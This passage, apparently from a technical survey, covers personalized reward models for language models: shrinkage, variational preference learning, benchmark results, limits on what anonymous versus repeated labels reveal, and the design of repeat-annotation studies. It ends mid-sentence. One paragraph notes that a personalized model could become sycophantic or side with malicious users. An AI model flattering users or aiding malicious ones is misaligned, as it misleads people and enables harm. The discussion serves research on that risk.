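The two policies perform equally well when about 27% of the variance lies between people. Below that share, personalizing on one label serves people worse than ignoring their differences.

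### What a second label adds

A developer who knew the make-up of the population could do better than follow labels blindly. In MIXED, 40% of people lean towards tea and choose it with probability 0.775, while the other 60% choose it with probability 0.15. By Bayes' rule, someone who has chosen tea once leans towards tea with probability

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.775}{0.40 \times 0.775 + 0.60 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.31}{0.40} = 0.775.$$

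If the same person chooses tea again, both likelihoods are squared and the probability rises to 0.240/0.254, or about 95%.

If a person's two labels differ, the chance that they lean towards coffee is 52%, almost what it was before the developer had any labels. Two matching labels make the developer surer but don't change which drink they give, since the first label already pointed to it. A second label therefore barely changes the share of people served, which goes from 82% to 83%. A third label breaks the ties and raises the share to 91%, and five labels raise it to 95%.

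In NOISE, the same calculation never leads to recommending tea, because the starting probability that anyone leans towards tea is zero. In the Thurstone population with a tenth of the variance between people, about 70% of those who chose tea once lean towards coffee, so the developer should ignore a single tea label there too.

### Shrinkage

Taken literally, a single coffee label puts a person's choice probability at 1 and a single tea label puts it at 0. A better estimate starts from the group's 60% and moves only part of the way. Let $y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ chose coffee and 0 otherwise. The best estimate of their choice probability is

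$$\hat p_i = 0.60 + w\,(y_i - 0.60), \qquad w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{0.60 \times 0.40}.$$

The denominator is the total variance of the labels, and $w$ is the fraction that comes from persistent disagreement. The remaining fraction, $1-w$, comes from choice noise and determines how strongly the estimate is pulled back towards the group, an effect called shrinkage. The label has no effect on the estimate in NOISE, where $w$ is 0, and fully determines it in SPLIT, where $w$ is 1. In MIXED, $w$ is 0.39, so the estimate is 76% after a coffee label and 37% after a tea label.

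With $n$ labels from the same person, the weight on that person's own average becomes $nw/(1+(n-1)w)$. In MIXED, this weight passes one half at the second label. In the Thurstone population with a tenth of the variance between people, $w$ is only about 0.06, and it takes about 15 labels for the person's own average to count as much as the group's. No fixed number of labels per user is enough everywhere, and a developer can't work out the right number without estimating $w$, which requires several labels from the same people.

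### How reward models borrow from other people

Nobody will label the drinks prompt 15 times. Personal reward models instead pool a person's choices across many prompts, and fill the gaps with what other people chose. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, represent each person by a short list of weights on shared base rewards:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_k v_{ik}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

One base reward might favour brevity and another warmth, though what each measures is learned in training rather than set by the developer. Fitting a separate model to each person's few comparisons would overfit, treating their noise as taste. Cai and colleagues therefore start everyone from the same weights, chosen so that a few training steps on some of a person's labels will improve predictions of the rest. Stopping after a few steps keeps the weights near the shared start, which has much the same effect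 as shrinkage. Their method also gives users whose labels are hard to predict more influence during training, so that it doesn't neglect people with unusual tastes. But noisy labels are also hard to predict, and the training loss looks the same in both cases.

Other methods assume a limited number of types. PAL describes each user as a blend of a few prototypes, which extends the Bayes calculation above from two types to several. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a description of the user and a set of scoring rules, then averages the resulting scores with scores based on similar users. The two sets of scores have equal weight however many labels the user has given, whereas the shrinkage formula would give the user's own record more weight as it grew.

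### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced a method, VPL for short, that many later papers use as a baseline. An encoder reads several labelled pairs from one person and produces a probability distribution over a vector $z$, a list of numbers that summarizes the person's tastes. The reward model then scores a response given both the text and a $z$ drawn from that distribution. Training maximizes

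$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(y \mid A, B, z)\big] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{labels})\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards vectors that help predict the person's choices $y$. The second acts as shrinkage by penalizing distributions that differ from $p(z)$, a starting distribution that everyone shares. The strength of this penalty depends on $\kappa$, which Poddar and colleagues set to zero in their main language experiments, leaving only the first term.

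For those experiments, the team built simulated users from UltraFeedback, a public collection that scores each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. One user always chose the more helpful response and the other always chose the more honest one. The team kept only the roughly 4,000 pairs on which the two disagreed. An ordinary reward model can't predict more than 50% of these choices correctly, because each response in a pair was chosen by one of the users. A version built on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted 49.8% correctly, while VPL reached 74.8% after seeing eight labels from the user. With four simulated users, one for each quality, the ordinary model predicted 53.5% correctly and VPL 61.5%.

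The two-user data are SPLIT at 50–50 with every point of agreement removed, so the 25-point gain shows what personalization can achieve when users always disagree and each user's labels are consistent. Two further tests come closer to the other populations. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels that the encoder read about each user, VPL still did better than the ordinary model. When they flipped half, which leaves no information about the user, the two models did equally well. When they trained on a single simulated user who always preferred honesty, VPL scored 77.2% and the ordinary model 77.0%, because there were no differences between users to learn. Neither test trained VPL on noisy labels from people who share a preference, which is the case where following individual labels does harm.

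The encoder can also fail to separate people who do differ. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) plots VPL's vectors for users with known preference types and finds that the types are indistinguishable in some settings.

### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users remain common. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests on the same two-user and four-user data, with four labels per user and the same types of user in training and testing. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), GPT-4o simulated 1,500 people from the PRISM dataset, based on what they had said about themselves. Such users disagree in ways that the researchers built in or a language model could guess.

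Tests on real people usually measure how many of a person's held-out labels a model predicts, and choice noise limits that score. In MIXED, a developer who knew everyone's lean could give 100% of people the right drink but would predict only 82% of their labels. The rule that follows one past label gives 82% of people the right drink and predicts 71% of labels, while an ordinary model predicts 60%. A modest gain in label accuracy can therefore accompany a larger gain in the share of people who get the right drink.

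Even so, early results were poor. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) assembled real choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users, who labelled a median of 7 pairs each, and 723 PRISM participants, who labelled a median of 22. They kept prompts that seemed open to personal taste and pairs on which automated judges disagreed, which should favour personalization. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary reward model predicted 68% of the Chatbot Arena choices, while VPL predicted 55%, and PAL and a third personal method 57% each. On PRISM, the ordinary model predicted 64% and the personal methods 54% to 58%.

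The ordinary model had an advantage because it trained on the full collections and the personal methods did not. A fairer comparison is between that model with and without a written description of each user, which a language model inferred from the user's past choices. Adding the description changed accuracy by less than 1.3 points in either direction across three model sizes and both datasets.

Newer methods do better. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several in *PerSPL*, using two benchmarks with simulated users and two with real users. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly for users whose labels were in the training data. "Ordinary" is the better of two reward models that don't distinguish between users. LoRe gives each user weights on shared base rewards, and MRM is the method of Cai and colleagues.

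| Benchmark | Users | Ordinary | LoRe | MRM | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | simulated | 88.8 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | simulated | 67.0 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 labels each | real | 64.5 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 25 labels each | real | 80.3 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 83.0 |

On Reddit summaries, the gain is about as large as with simulated users. On Chatbot Arena, LoRe and MRM gain a point or less, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. PerSPL gains more, but it trains on unlabelled responses that the other methods don't use, so its lead over the ordinary models isn't due only to personalization.

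Even a few labels from a user can help. When Ryan and colleagues prompted a 70-billion-parameter model with a user's history from Chatbot Arena, its accuracy rose by about 0.8 points per label between 2 and 15 labels, and five labels were enough to beat the same model without any history. In the Reddit data, going from 100 labels to 150 raised PerSPL's accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.9% and did not change MRM's.

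### Asking people which model they prefer

Predicting a person's labels is only an indirect test of whether a model can write responses that person likes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after they had rated responses. Each participant wrote a prompt and picked the best of four models' replies without knowing which model wrote which.

| Model | Share of first choices |
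|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings, with a learned vector for each person | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings, pooled | 28.5% |
| Off-the-shelf Llama | 22.0% |
| Llama with a description of the person in its prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement over the off-the-shelf model came from the pooled ratings. Between the two fine-tuned models, the personal one won about 53% of the choices that went to either, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. After several turns of conversation, the two no longer differed significantly in how often people ranked them first, although the personal model kept a lead of 1.5 points on a 100-point rating scale. (The prompted model's poor showing owes a good deal to its shorter replies, and larger models may use such descriptions better.)

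The calculations predict a small gain from personalization if people mostly share preferences, or if their ratings are so noisy that a few dozen reveal little. Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that people wrote their own prompts. A prompt often reveals a good deal about the person asking, so a model trained on pooled ratings may already adapt to them without knowing who they are. A change in participants' views seems a less likely explanation, since 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still held.

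The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated user saw the participant's own four conversations and picked the same favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings of those conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulation put the fine-tuned models above the other two, as people had, but it reversed the order of the personal and pooled models, which is the most important comparison for a researcher testing personalization.

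### People whose type is unknown

A new user has no labels, so in MIXED the developer can do no better than suggest coffee, and the PRISM-X model gives every newcomer the same generic vector. Labels on other prompts help only if those labels are related to the preference in question. A student's choices between drafts of an essay may not help predict whether they need to hear about the Pell Grant.

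Asking the person is often the simplest remedy. The right questions are ones that different types of people would answer differently. Poddar and colleagues chose questions this way in simulated robot tasks and needed half as many to reach the same performance. Users may not mind being asked, since Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the acceptability of asking people for judgments or stated preferences at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for inferring preferences from things like demographics or chat history.

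### Stable differences that personalization should leave alone

Persistent disagreement is necessary for personalization to help, but it isn't sufficient. Someone who always picks the answer that names Jacob Zuma as president is consistent, and each further label makes a personal reward model favor that answer more strongly for them. The same is true of someone who reliably prefers flattery or dangerous instructions. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that a personalized model could become sycophantic or side with malicious users, and propose that developers list the topics on which it should not adapt. Someone has to choose those topics, because they can't be determined from the labels.

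Annotators may also agree about what they want but understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose annotators choose the more helpful of two replies to someone who has lost their job. One reply lists practical steps and the other offers sympathy. If 60% of annotators take "helpful" to mean actionable and the rest take it to mean supportive, each may give the same answer every time, and the labels will look exactly like SPLIT. All of them might still want sympathy first if they lost their own jobs, but a model personalized on these labels would give 60% of them a list of practical steps.

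Repeating the question can't expose this, because the annotators' readings are as stable as tastes would be. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criterion, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. They say the developer should fix the instrument instead of personalizing if interpretation is the cause. In the job-loss example, the developer could ask separately which reply is more practical, which is more comforting and which the annotator would rather receive. If nearly everyone then gives the same answer to the last question, the original split came from the wording.

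The distinction isn't always clear, since a person may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they value support. Instructions that impose one definition would then remove a real difference along with the misunderstanding, so the question about what annotators would want for themselves is worth keeping. In the VPL results, a simulated user who always picks the more helpful response and another who always picks the more honest one could likewise be two people with different values, or two annotators with different ideas of what "better" meant.

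## Why one label per person cannot separate the two explanations and two labels can

Shrinkage and the choice between collapse and personalization both depend on how much of the variation in labels comes from lasting differences between people. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer cannot determine this from anonymous labels, however many they collect, but can from two labels per person. They assume no particular formula for choice, so the result holds even if people don't choose as the Thurstone or Bradley–Terry model describes.

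### Three quantities behind a split

A label for coffee counts as +1 and a label for tea as −1. Saravanan and colleagues suppose that someone who looks at the pair may prefer coffee, prefer tea or have no strict preference. The last case covers ties, refusals and options the person can't compare. If the form requires a choice anyway, the person flips a fair coin.

Each person then has two numbers for the pair. One, $a$, is how often they have no strict preference. The other, $m$, is what their label would average over many repetitions. Someone who picks coffee with probability $p$ has $m = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is 1 for a person who always chooses coffee, −1 for a person who always chooses tea and 0 for a coin-flipper. Three population quantities follow:

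$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a].$$

The mean direction $\mu$ shows which drink people favour on balance, $\tau$ measures persistent disagreement, and $\alpha$ is the share of answers given without a strict preference. Since $m = 2p-1$, $\tau$ is four times the variance of people's choice probabilities. Unlike $\tau$, the variance of the labels also includes choice noise.

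For a 60–40 split, $\mu = 0.60 - 0.40 = 0.2$. Everyone in NOISE has $m = 0.2$, so $\tau = 0$. In SPLIT, $m$ is either 1 or −1, so $m^2$ is always 1 and $\tau = 1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$. In MIXED, $m$ is 0.7 for 60% of people and −0.55 for the other 40%. The mean of $m^2$ is 0.294 + 0.121 = 0.415, so $\tau = 0.415 - 0.04 = 0.375$.

### What anonymous labels determine

Suppose a developer picks $n$ people at random from a large population and gets one label from each. Someone with average label $m$ chooses coffee with probability $(1+m)/2$, including the times they choose by coin flip. The developer doesn't know any individual's $m$, so the chance that a given label is coffee is the population average, $(1+\mu)/2 = 0.60$, which contains neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$.

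The labels come from separate people, so they are independent. Any particular sequence of $n$ labels with $k$ for coffee therefore has the same probability, $0.6^k \times 0.4^{\,n-k}$, in NOISE, SPLIT and MIXED. Since this holds for every dataset the developer could receive, no analysis of the labels can favour one population over the others.

The number of coffee labels in a batch of 100 has a standard deviation of 4.9 in every case, even in SPLIT, where each person always gives the same answer. The total in SPLIT varies because different batches contain different people, whereas the variation in NOISE comes from how people happen to answer.

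Saravanan and colleagues show that no test of which population is the true one can guarantee a lower error rate than a coin flip. Suppose a procedure reads the labels and outputs either NOISE or SPLIT. If it outputs SPLIT 30% of the time when the population is NOISE, it also outputs SPLIT 30% of the time when the population is SPLIT, because the labels have the same distribution in both cases. It is therefore wrong 30% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. These two error rates add up to 100% for any procedure, so the larger is always at least 50%. A hundred million annotators would be enough to tell whether the split is 60.00% or 60.01%, but they would not lower this limit.

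A better reward model would not help, because Pukdee and colleagues found that even a perfect fit recovers only the 60%. Anonymous labels on other pairs don't help by themselves either. Saravanan and colleagues show how to build a population with any permitted values of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ on one pair, whatever its values on the other pairs. An analysis that infers differences between people from pooled choices among several options, such as snacks, has to assume something about how one person's choices are related.

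### How wide the range is

Limits on $\tau$ and $\alpha$ follow from what one person can do. Someone who has no strict preference a fraction $a$ of the time gets an average label of zero from those occasions, so $|m|$ can't exceed $1-a$. Because $|m|$ is at most 1, $m^2$ can't exceed $|m|$, and so it can't exceed $1-a$ either. Averaging both inequalities over people gives

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \mu^2 - \alpha.$$

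For a 60–40 split, $\alpha$ can be anything up to 0.8. If $\alpha$ is zero, $\tau$ can take any value from 0 to 0.96, because a population with a share $\lambda$ of its people from SPLIT and the rest from NOISE has $\tau = 0.96\lambda$ and still splits 60–40. The population in which 20% of people always choose coffee and 80% flip a coin is at the far corner of the region, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\tau = 0.16$.

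The fair coin is an optimistic assumption, because people without a preference may lean towards one response. If their forced labels average $c$ instead of zero, anonymous labels determine only $\mu + c\alpha$. In the earlier example of annotators who had no opinion but favoured longer responses, $\mu = -0.2$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $c = 0.4$, so $\mu + c\alpha = 0.12$, which gives the 56–44 split. If $c$ is unknown, a 60–40 split for coffee could come from a population in which 40% of people prefer tea, nobody prefers coffee, and the other 60% tick coffee because it is first on the form.

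### Asking the same person twice

Now suppose each person labels the pair twice, and call the labels $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. For a given person, each has mean $m$. If the two answers are independent once we know who is answering, their product has mean $m^2$. Averaging over people gives $\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2] = \mathbb{E}[m^2] = \mu^2 + \tau$, and therefore

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 Y_2] - \mu^2 = \mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2).$$

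Noise adds nothing to this covariance, because a slip on the first occasion does not affect the answer on the second. One answer helps predict the other only because people differ in lasting ways.

The product $Y_1Y_2$ is +1 when the answers agree and −1 when they differ, so the same result can be written in terms of disagreement rates. Labels from two different people are independent and each has mean $\mu$, so they differ with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$. Two labels from one person differ with probability $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$. Subtracting gives

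$$\text{disagreement between people} - \text{disagreement within a person} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Two different people agree 52% of the time in every population with a 60–40 split, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. How often one person gives the same answer twice varies widely across these populations. In MIXED, the probability is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 for a person on the coffee side and 0.775² + 0.225² = 0.651 for a person on the tea side. The average, weighted 60–40, is 71%.

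| Population | $\tau$ | Two different people agree | A person agrees with their own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOISE | 0 | 52% | 52% |
| Normal tastes, a tenth of the variance between people | 0.06 | 52% | 55% |
| 20% always choose coffee, 80% flip a coin | 0.16 | 52% | 60% |
| MIXED | 0.375 | 52% | 71% |
| SPLIT | 0.96 | 52% | 100% |

These rates also give the shrinkage weight $w$. It equals $\tau/(1-\mu^2)$, the gap between the two disagreement rates divided by the disagreement rate between people. In MIXED, people disagree with others 48% of the time and with themselves 29.25% of the time. The difference of 18.75 points is 39% of 48, which matches the earlier value of $w$.

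In the second row's population, 21% of people lean towards tea, but people agree with themselves only slightly more often than with strangers (55% versus 52%). A developer would need over 1,000 repeat pairs to tell these two rates apart reliably.

### When the two answers are not independent

The derivation assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws with the same choice probability. If people remember their first answer and copy it, or if they favour whichever response comes first and the order never changes, their two answers agree too often and $\tau$ comes out too high. A short interval between the questions can also hide changes in a person's preference. Someone who wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening will look perfectly consistent if both questions come before noon.

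Deliberate variety lowers the covariance instead, as when a person chooses tea the second time because they chose coffee the first time. Since $\tau$ is a variance and can't be negative, a covariance clearly below zero would show that the assumption had failed. Copying can't be detected this way, because it produces the same high agreement as firm preferences.

Even when the assumption holds, $\tau$ counts every stable difference between people, including differences in how they read the task.

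Repeats also provide little information about $\alpha$. The NOISE results would look the same if everybody had no strict preference on 80% of occasions and preferred coffee on the other 20%. In MIXED, $\alpha$ could be anything up to 0.585. Repeats force $\alpha$ to zero only in SPLIT, since nobody who chose at random could be so consistent. The developer can measure $\alpha$ directly by putting a "no preference" button on the form and counting how many people press it. Without repeats, the button reveals $\mu$ and $\alpha$ but not $\tau$. If people see the button on both occasions, the developer also learns whether the same people keep pressing it, and whether those people tend to favour one of the drinks when they do choose.

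### Estimating persistent disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues imagine a developer who has a large stock of anonymous labels and collects repeats from a smaller group. Let $\hat\mu$ be the average of $n_B$ anonymous labels, and $\hat\nu$ the average of $Y_1Y_2$ over $n_R$ repeat pairs. The estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \hat\nu - \hat\mu^2.$$

If 71 of 100 people repeat their answer, $\hat\nu = 0.71 - 0.29 = 0.42$. With $\hat\mu = 0.2$, the estimate is 0.42 − 0.04 = 0.38, close to the true value for MIXED.

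On average this estimate is slightly too low. Sampling error makes $\hat\mu$ land above or below $\mu$, and squaring turns errors in both directions into an excess, which the formula then subtracts. The shortfall is exactly $(1-\mu^2)/n_B$. With 100 anonymous labels it is about 0.01, which hardly matters, but with 10 labels it is 0.096, a quarter of the true $\tau$ in MIXED. Replacing $\hat\mu^2$ with

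$$\frac{n_B\,\hat\mu^2 - 1}{n_B - 1}$$

removes the bias. With the figures above, the corrected estimate is 0.42 − 0.03 = 0.39.

They also bound the chance of a large error in the uncorrected estimate:

$$P\big(|\hat\tau - \tau| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-n_R\varepsilon^2/8} + 2e^{-n_B\varepsilon^2/32}.$$

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 3,500 repeat pairs and 14,000 anonymous labels for a single comparison, if the 5% chance of error beyond that limit is divided equally between the two terms. The bound is very cautious because it has to hold for every possible population. For MIXED, the usual normal approximation gives about 320 repeat pairs if anonymous labels are plentiful.

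### A rule for choosing between averaging, personalizing and asking

The developer uses the estimates to choose among Saravanan and colleagues' three remedies. If $\hat\alpha$ is above a threshold, they ask a further question. Otherwise, they personalize if $\hat\tau$ is above a threshold and average the labels if it is not.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the rule on 360 simulated comparisons, with both thresholds at 0.15. One third of the comparisons had little persistent disagreement and few hidden non-answers ($\tau = \alpha = 0.02$), one third had persistent disagreement ($\tau = 0.35$), and one third had many non-answers ($\alpha = 0.35$). The same values of $\mu$ appeared in each third, so the anonymous labels did not help identify the right action. Each comparison had 512 anonymous labels, 2 to 64 repeat pairs, and the same number of labels as repeat pairs from a form that let people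 abstain.

With anonymous labels alone, the best strategy was to give the same answer every time, which was right for a third of the comparisons. With repeat labels added, it was possible to identify the comparisons that called for personalization, but those that called for a further question still looked like noise. With abstentions added instead, it was possible to identify the comparisons that called for a further question, but not to tell noise from persistent disagreement. Identifying all three kinds of comparison required both repeat labels and abstentions.

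The simulation generated its labels from the same model as the proofs, so it tests the mathematics but not whether real annotators fit the assumptions. It also shows how much data the rule needs. With 64 repeat pairs, $\hat\tau$ has a standard error of about 0.12, and comparisons with $\tau = 0.02$ lie only 0.13 below the threshold, so the rule should still misclassify roughly one in seven of them. The paper's guarantee of classifying all 360 comparisons correctly with 95% confidence would require about 20,000 repeat pairs for each.

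### Average utility and linked labels

Collapse has the same problem. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result of Procaccia and colleagues to prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average utility from anonymous labels, whatever the continuous relation between utility and choice.

One of their proofs makes all but one person in $\gamma$ indifferent and multiplies the utilities of the people who still care by $\gamma$. The average utilities stay the same, but almost every label now comes from a coin flip. For example, suppose one person in 1,000 values coffee 1,000 units above tea and the rest don't care. The average gap is 1 unit in coffee's favour, and the labels split 50.05 to 49.95. If that person values tea more instead, the average gap is 1 unit in tea's favour and the split reverses. If only one person in a million cares, and by a million units, the average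 gap is still 1 unit but the split is a thousand times closer to even. No fixed number of labels is therefore enough to reliably tell which drink has the higher average utility, even for a developer who knows that the gap is exactly 1 unit.

Shirali and colleagues show that M-estimators cannot recover the variance of the utility gap across people either, which would have allowed at least an approximate correction. M-estimators are methods that choose the answer with the lowest total loss over the labels, including maximum likelihood and most ways of training a model. With unlimited anonymous labels, the total loss for a pair depends on the population only through the average choice probability, which is the same in NOISE and SPLIT.

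They get around this with labels linked in twos. They train a model to predict the chance that one person makes two given choices. Let $J_1$ be the predicted chance that a person picks coffee on both occasions, and $J_2$ the chance that they pick coffee and then tea. Together these make up the share of first answers that are for coffee, so $J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2$ is the variance of people's choice probabilities, or $\tau/4$. Dividing by the square of the slope of the logistic curve converts it into utility units:

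$$V \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar d)^2},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average utility gap. In MIXED, $J_1 = 0.454$ and $J_2 = 0.146$, so the numerator is 0.094. Under Bradley–Terry, the coffee side values coffee 1.73 units above tea and the tea side values it 1.24 units below, which gives an average gap of 0.55 and a slope of 0.232. The estimate is 1.74, while the true variance is 2.12. It falls short because the formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line around the average, and few people in MIXED are near the average. In SPLIT the formula breaks down, because no finite utility gap makes a choice certain.

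Shirali and colleagues use $V$ to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on labels without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO treats the split as $\sigma(\bar d)$, which ignores differences between people. The correction adds $\tfrac12\sigma''(\bar d)\,V$. For MIXED, where the average gap is 0.55, the uncorrected formula predicts that 63% of labels are for coffee, and the corrected one predicts 58%. The true figure is 60%, so the correction overshoots but is closer. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle of the range, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average utility.

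The two linked labels can be on different prompts, which makes the data much easier to find. Every dataset that records who labelled what contains such pairs, whereas few contain repeats. But the formula for $V$ uses the model's prediction for a person who answers the same question twice. If nobody in the data has done so, the model must extrapolate from people who answered two different questions. Suppose someone has a lasting preference for coffee over tea that is unrelated to anything else they like. Their other labels wouldn't be correlated with it, so the model would treat it as noise. Only having the same person compare coffee and tea more than once would reveal it.

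With more information, a developer can calculate the average utility gap exactly. Suppose a panel with one member of every type labels each pair, and the developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that a unanimous panel chose coffee are the product of its members' odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of the members' utility gaps. For a panel with three people from the coffee side of MIXED and two from the tea side, the odds are 15.3 to 1. The logarithm is 2.73, and dividing by five gives the average gap of 0.55. However, such a panel is unanimous only 3.3% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains a model directly on the panel's verdicts and reaches the best policy must discard all the verdicts that aren't unanimous. They suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores instead.

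### Populations that two labels cannot tell apart

Two labels per person determine the mean and variance of people's choice probabilities, but many different populations have the same mean and variance. In each population below, 60% of labels favour coffee and a person's two labels match 71% of the time.

| Population | People who lean towards coffee | People served by following one past label | People who split four answers evenly |
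|---|---|---|---|
| MIXED: two camps | 60% | 82% | 13% |
| Normal tastes, with 58% of the variance between people | 63% | 78% | 17% |
| 23% always choose coffee, 16% always choose tea, 61% choose coffee six times in ten | 84% | 76% | 21% |

The first population has two camps. The second has a single bell curve of tastes, and the third has two firm minorities on either side of a large group that wavers. Always suggesting coffee serves everyone who leans towards coffee. Following each person's past label serves more people in the first two populations but fewer in the third. The data from two labels are identical in all three, and applying the rule with a threshold of 0.15 would lead to personalization each time.

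The right threshold therefore depends on how tastes are distributed in the population. If tastes follow a bell curve and labels split 60–40, following one past label starts to beat always suggesting coffee when $\tau$ reaches about 0.16. If the population is a blend of SPLIT and NOISE, $\tau$ has to reach 0.48.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) explains why this happens for any fixed number of labels. A person with choice probability $p$ gives a particular sequence of $d$ answers, $k$ of them for coffee, with probability $p^k(1-p)^{d-k}$. Expanding this expression gives no power of $p$ higher than $p^d$, so its average over the population depends only on the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$, called the first $d$ moments. Two populations that share those moments produce the same distribution of answers, however many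 people answer. One label per person gives only the first moment, which is the split itself, and a second label adds the variance.

A person's utility gap under Bradley–Terry is proportional to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is not a polynomial in $p$. Aiyer and Shao use this to construct, for every $d$, two populations that produce identical data with $d$ labels per person but have opposite rankings by average utility. All the utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the extreme preferences in the dilution argument. When utilities are bounded this way and everyone is equally noisy, the differences that can stay hidden shrink exponentially as $d$ grows.

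Recovering the whole distribution of choice probabilities is slower. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) estimates it from the first $t$ moments, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The error is the average distance the estimated choice probabilities would have to move to match the true distribution. For the populations in the table, a third label would add almost nothing, because the share of people who choose coffee three times in a row is 37% in each. A fourth label would begin to separate them, because people with probabilities in the middle of the range are the most likely to choose each option twice.

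## Designing a repeated-annotation study

The covariance between people's first and second answers can overstate or understate persistent disagreement if annotators remember what they said, follow a habit, get tired or change their minds.

### When noise looks like stable preference

Suppose a share $c$ of second answers are copies of the first, and the rest are fresh. The covariance becomes

$$(1-c)\,\tau + c\,(1-\mu^2).$$

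In NOISE, where $\tau$ is zero and $\mu$ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.19 if people copy one answer in five. That is above the 0.15 threshold at which Saravanan and colleagues would personalize in their simulation. If people copied 39% of their answers, NOISE would produce the same 71% repeat agreement as MIXED.

The study has to prevent annotators from copying their earlier answers, because copying can't be detected from the answers alone. The form should hide earlier answers, and the second request should come days or weeks after the first. Filler pairs, which each person sees only once, make it harder to guess which comparisons will return. Memory for long responses may be poor anyway, since Wu's participants missed most of the secret swaps, but a one-word answer like "coffee" is much easier to remember.

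Paying for consistency would make the problem worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose mixing duplicate pairs into an annotator's batch and basing pay on how often the two answers agree. Their aim is to measure diligence. If an annotator is careful on a share $\eta$ of pairs and guesses on the rest, and a careful annotator's two answers differ with probability $\delta/2$, the agreement rate is

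$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\eta(1-\delta).$$

The rate depends only on the product $\eta(1-\delta)$, so it can't distinguish carelessness from close calls. Everyone in NOISE could be perfectly careful and still agree with themselves only 52% of the time, but with $\delta$ set to zero, the formula would estimate their diligence at 4%. An annotator could also earn the bonus by always choosing the longer response.

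Position on the screen needs separate treatment. Suppose people pick the left-hand response on a share $\lambda$ of occasions, whatever it is, and the software randomizes the order for each person. If it shows the same order both times, the covariance is $(1-\lambda)^2\tau + \lambda^2$. If it always swaps the order, the covariance is $(1-\lambda)^2\tau - \lambda^2$, so swapping every pair replaces an upward error with a downward one. Randomizing the order afresh each time makes the $\lambda^2$ terms cancel on average. It also yields a measure of the habit, because the covariances for same-order and swapped repeats differ by $2\lambda^2$. (The factor $(1-\lambda)^2$ remains, because a choice made by position contains no information about taste.)

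Another error can arise when the repeats and the anonymous labels come from different groups. Suppose there is no persistent disagreement, but the repeat panel chooses coffee 70% of the time and the larger pool 60%. The panel's average product is 0.4² = 0.16. Subtracting the pool's 0.2² leaves an apparent $\tau$ of 0.12. Drawing the panel at random from the pool avoids this, as does taking both averages from the panel.

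### When stable preference looks like noise

Fatigue, by contrast, lowers the covariance. In MIXED, it falls from 0.375 to 0.30 if tired annotators answer a fifth of the second round at random. Short sessions help, as does putting the repeats at random places in the batch instead of at the end.

Learning between rounds can bias the estimate of persistent disagreement in either direction. Suppose everyone in NOISE comes to like coffee more after seeing a few examples, and its share rises from 60% in the first round to 70% in the second. Subtracting the square of the first round's average would then give a positive estimate, and subtracting the square of the second round's average would give a negative one. Subtracting the product of the two averages instead removes the error. A practice batch before the first round should also reduce the learning.

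A real change of mind is harder to deal with, because the remedy for memory is a delay and a delay gives people time to change. Suppose that between two waves of labelling a share $g$ of people take on a new choice probability, drawn at random from the same population. The covariance shrinks to $(1-g)\tau$. A third wave can correct for this. If change continues at any steady or varying rate, the covariance between waves 1 and 3 shrinks by the product of the two factors, and therefore

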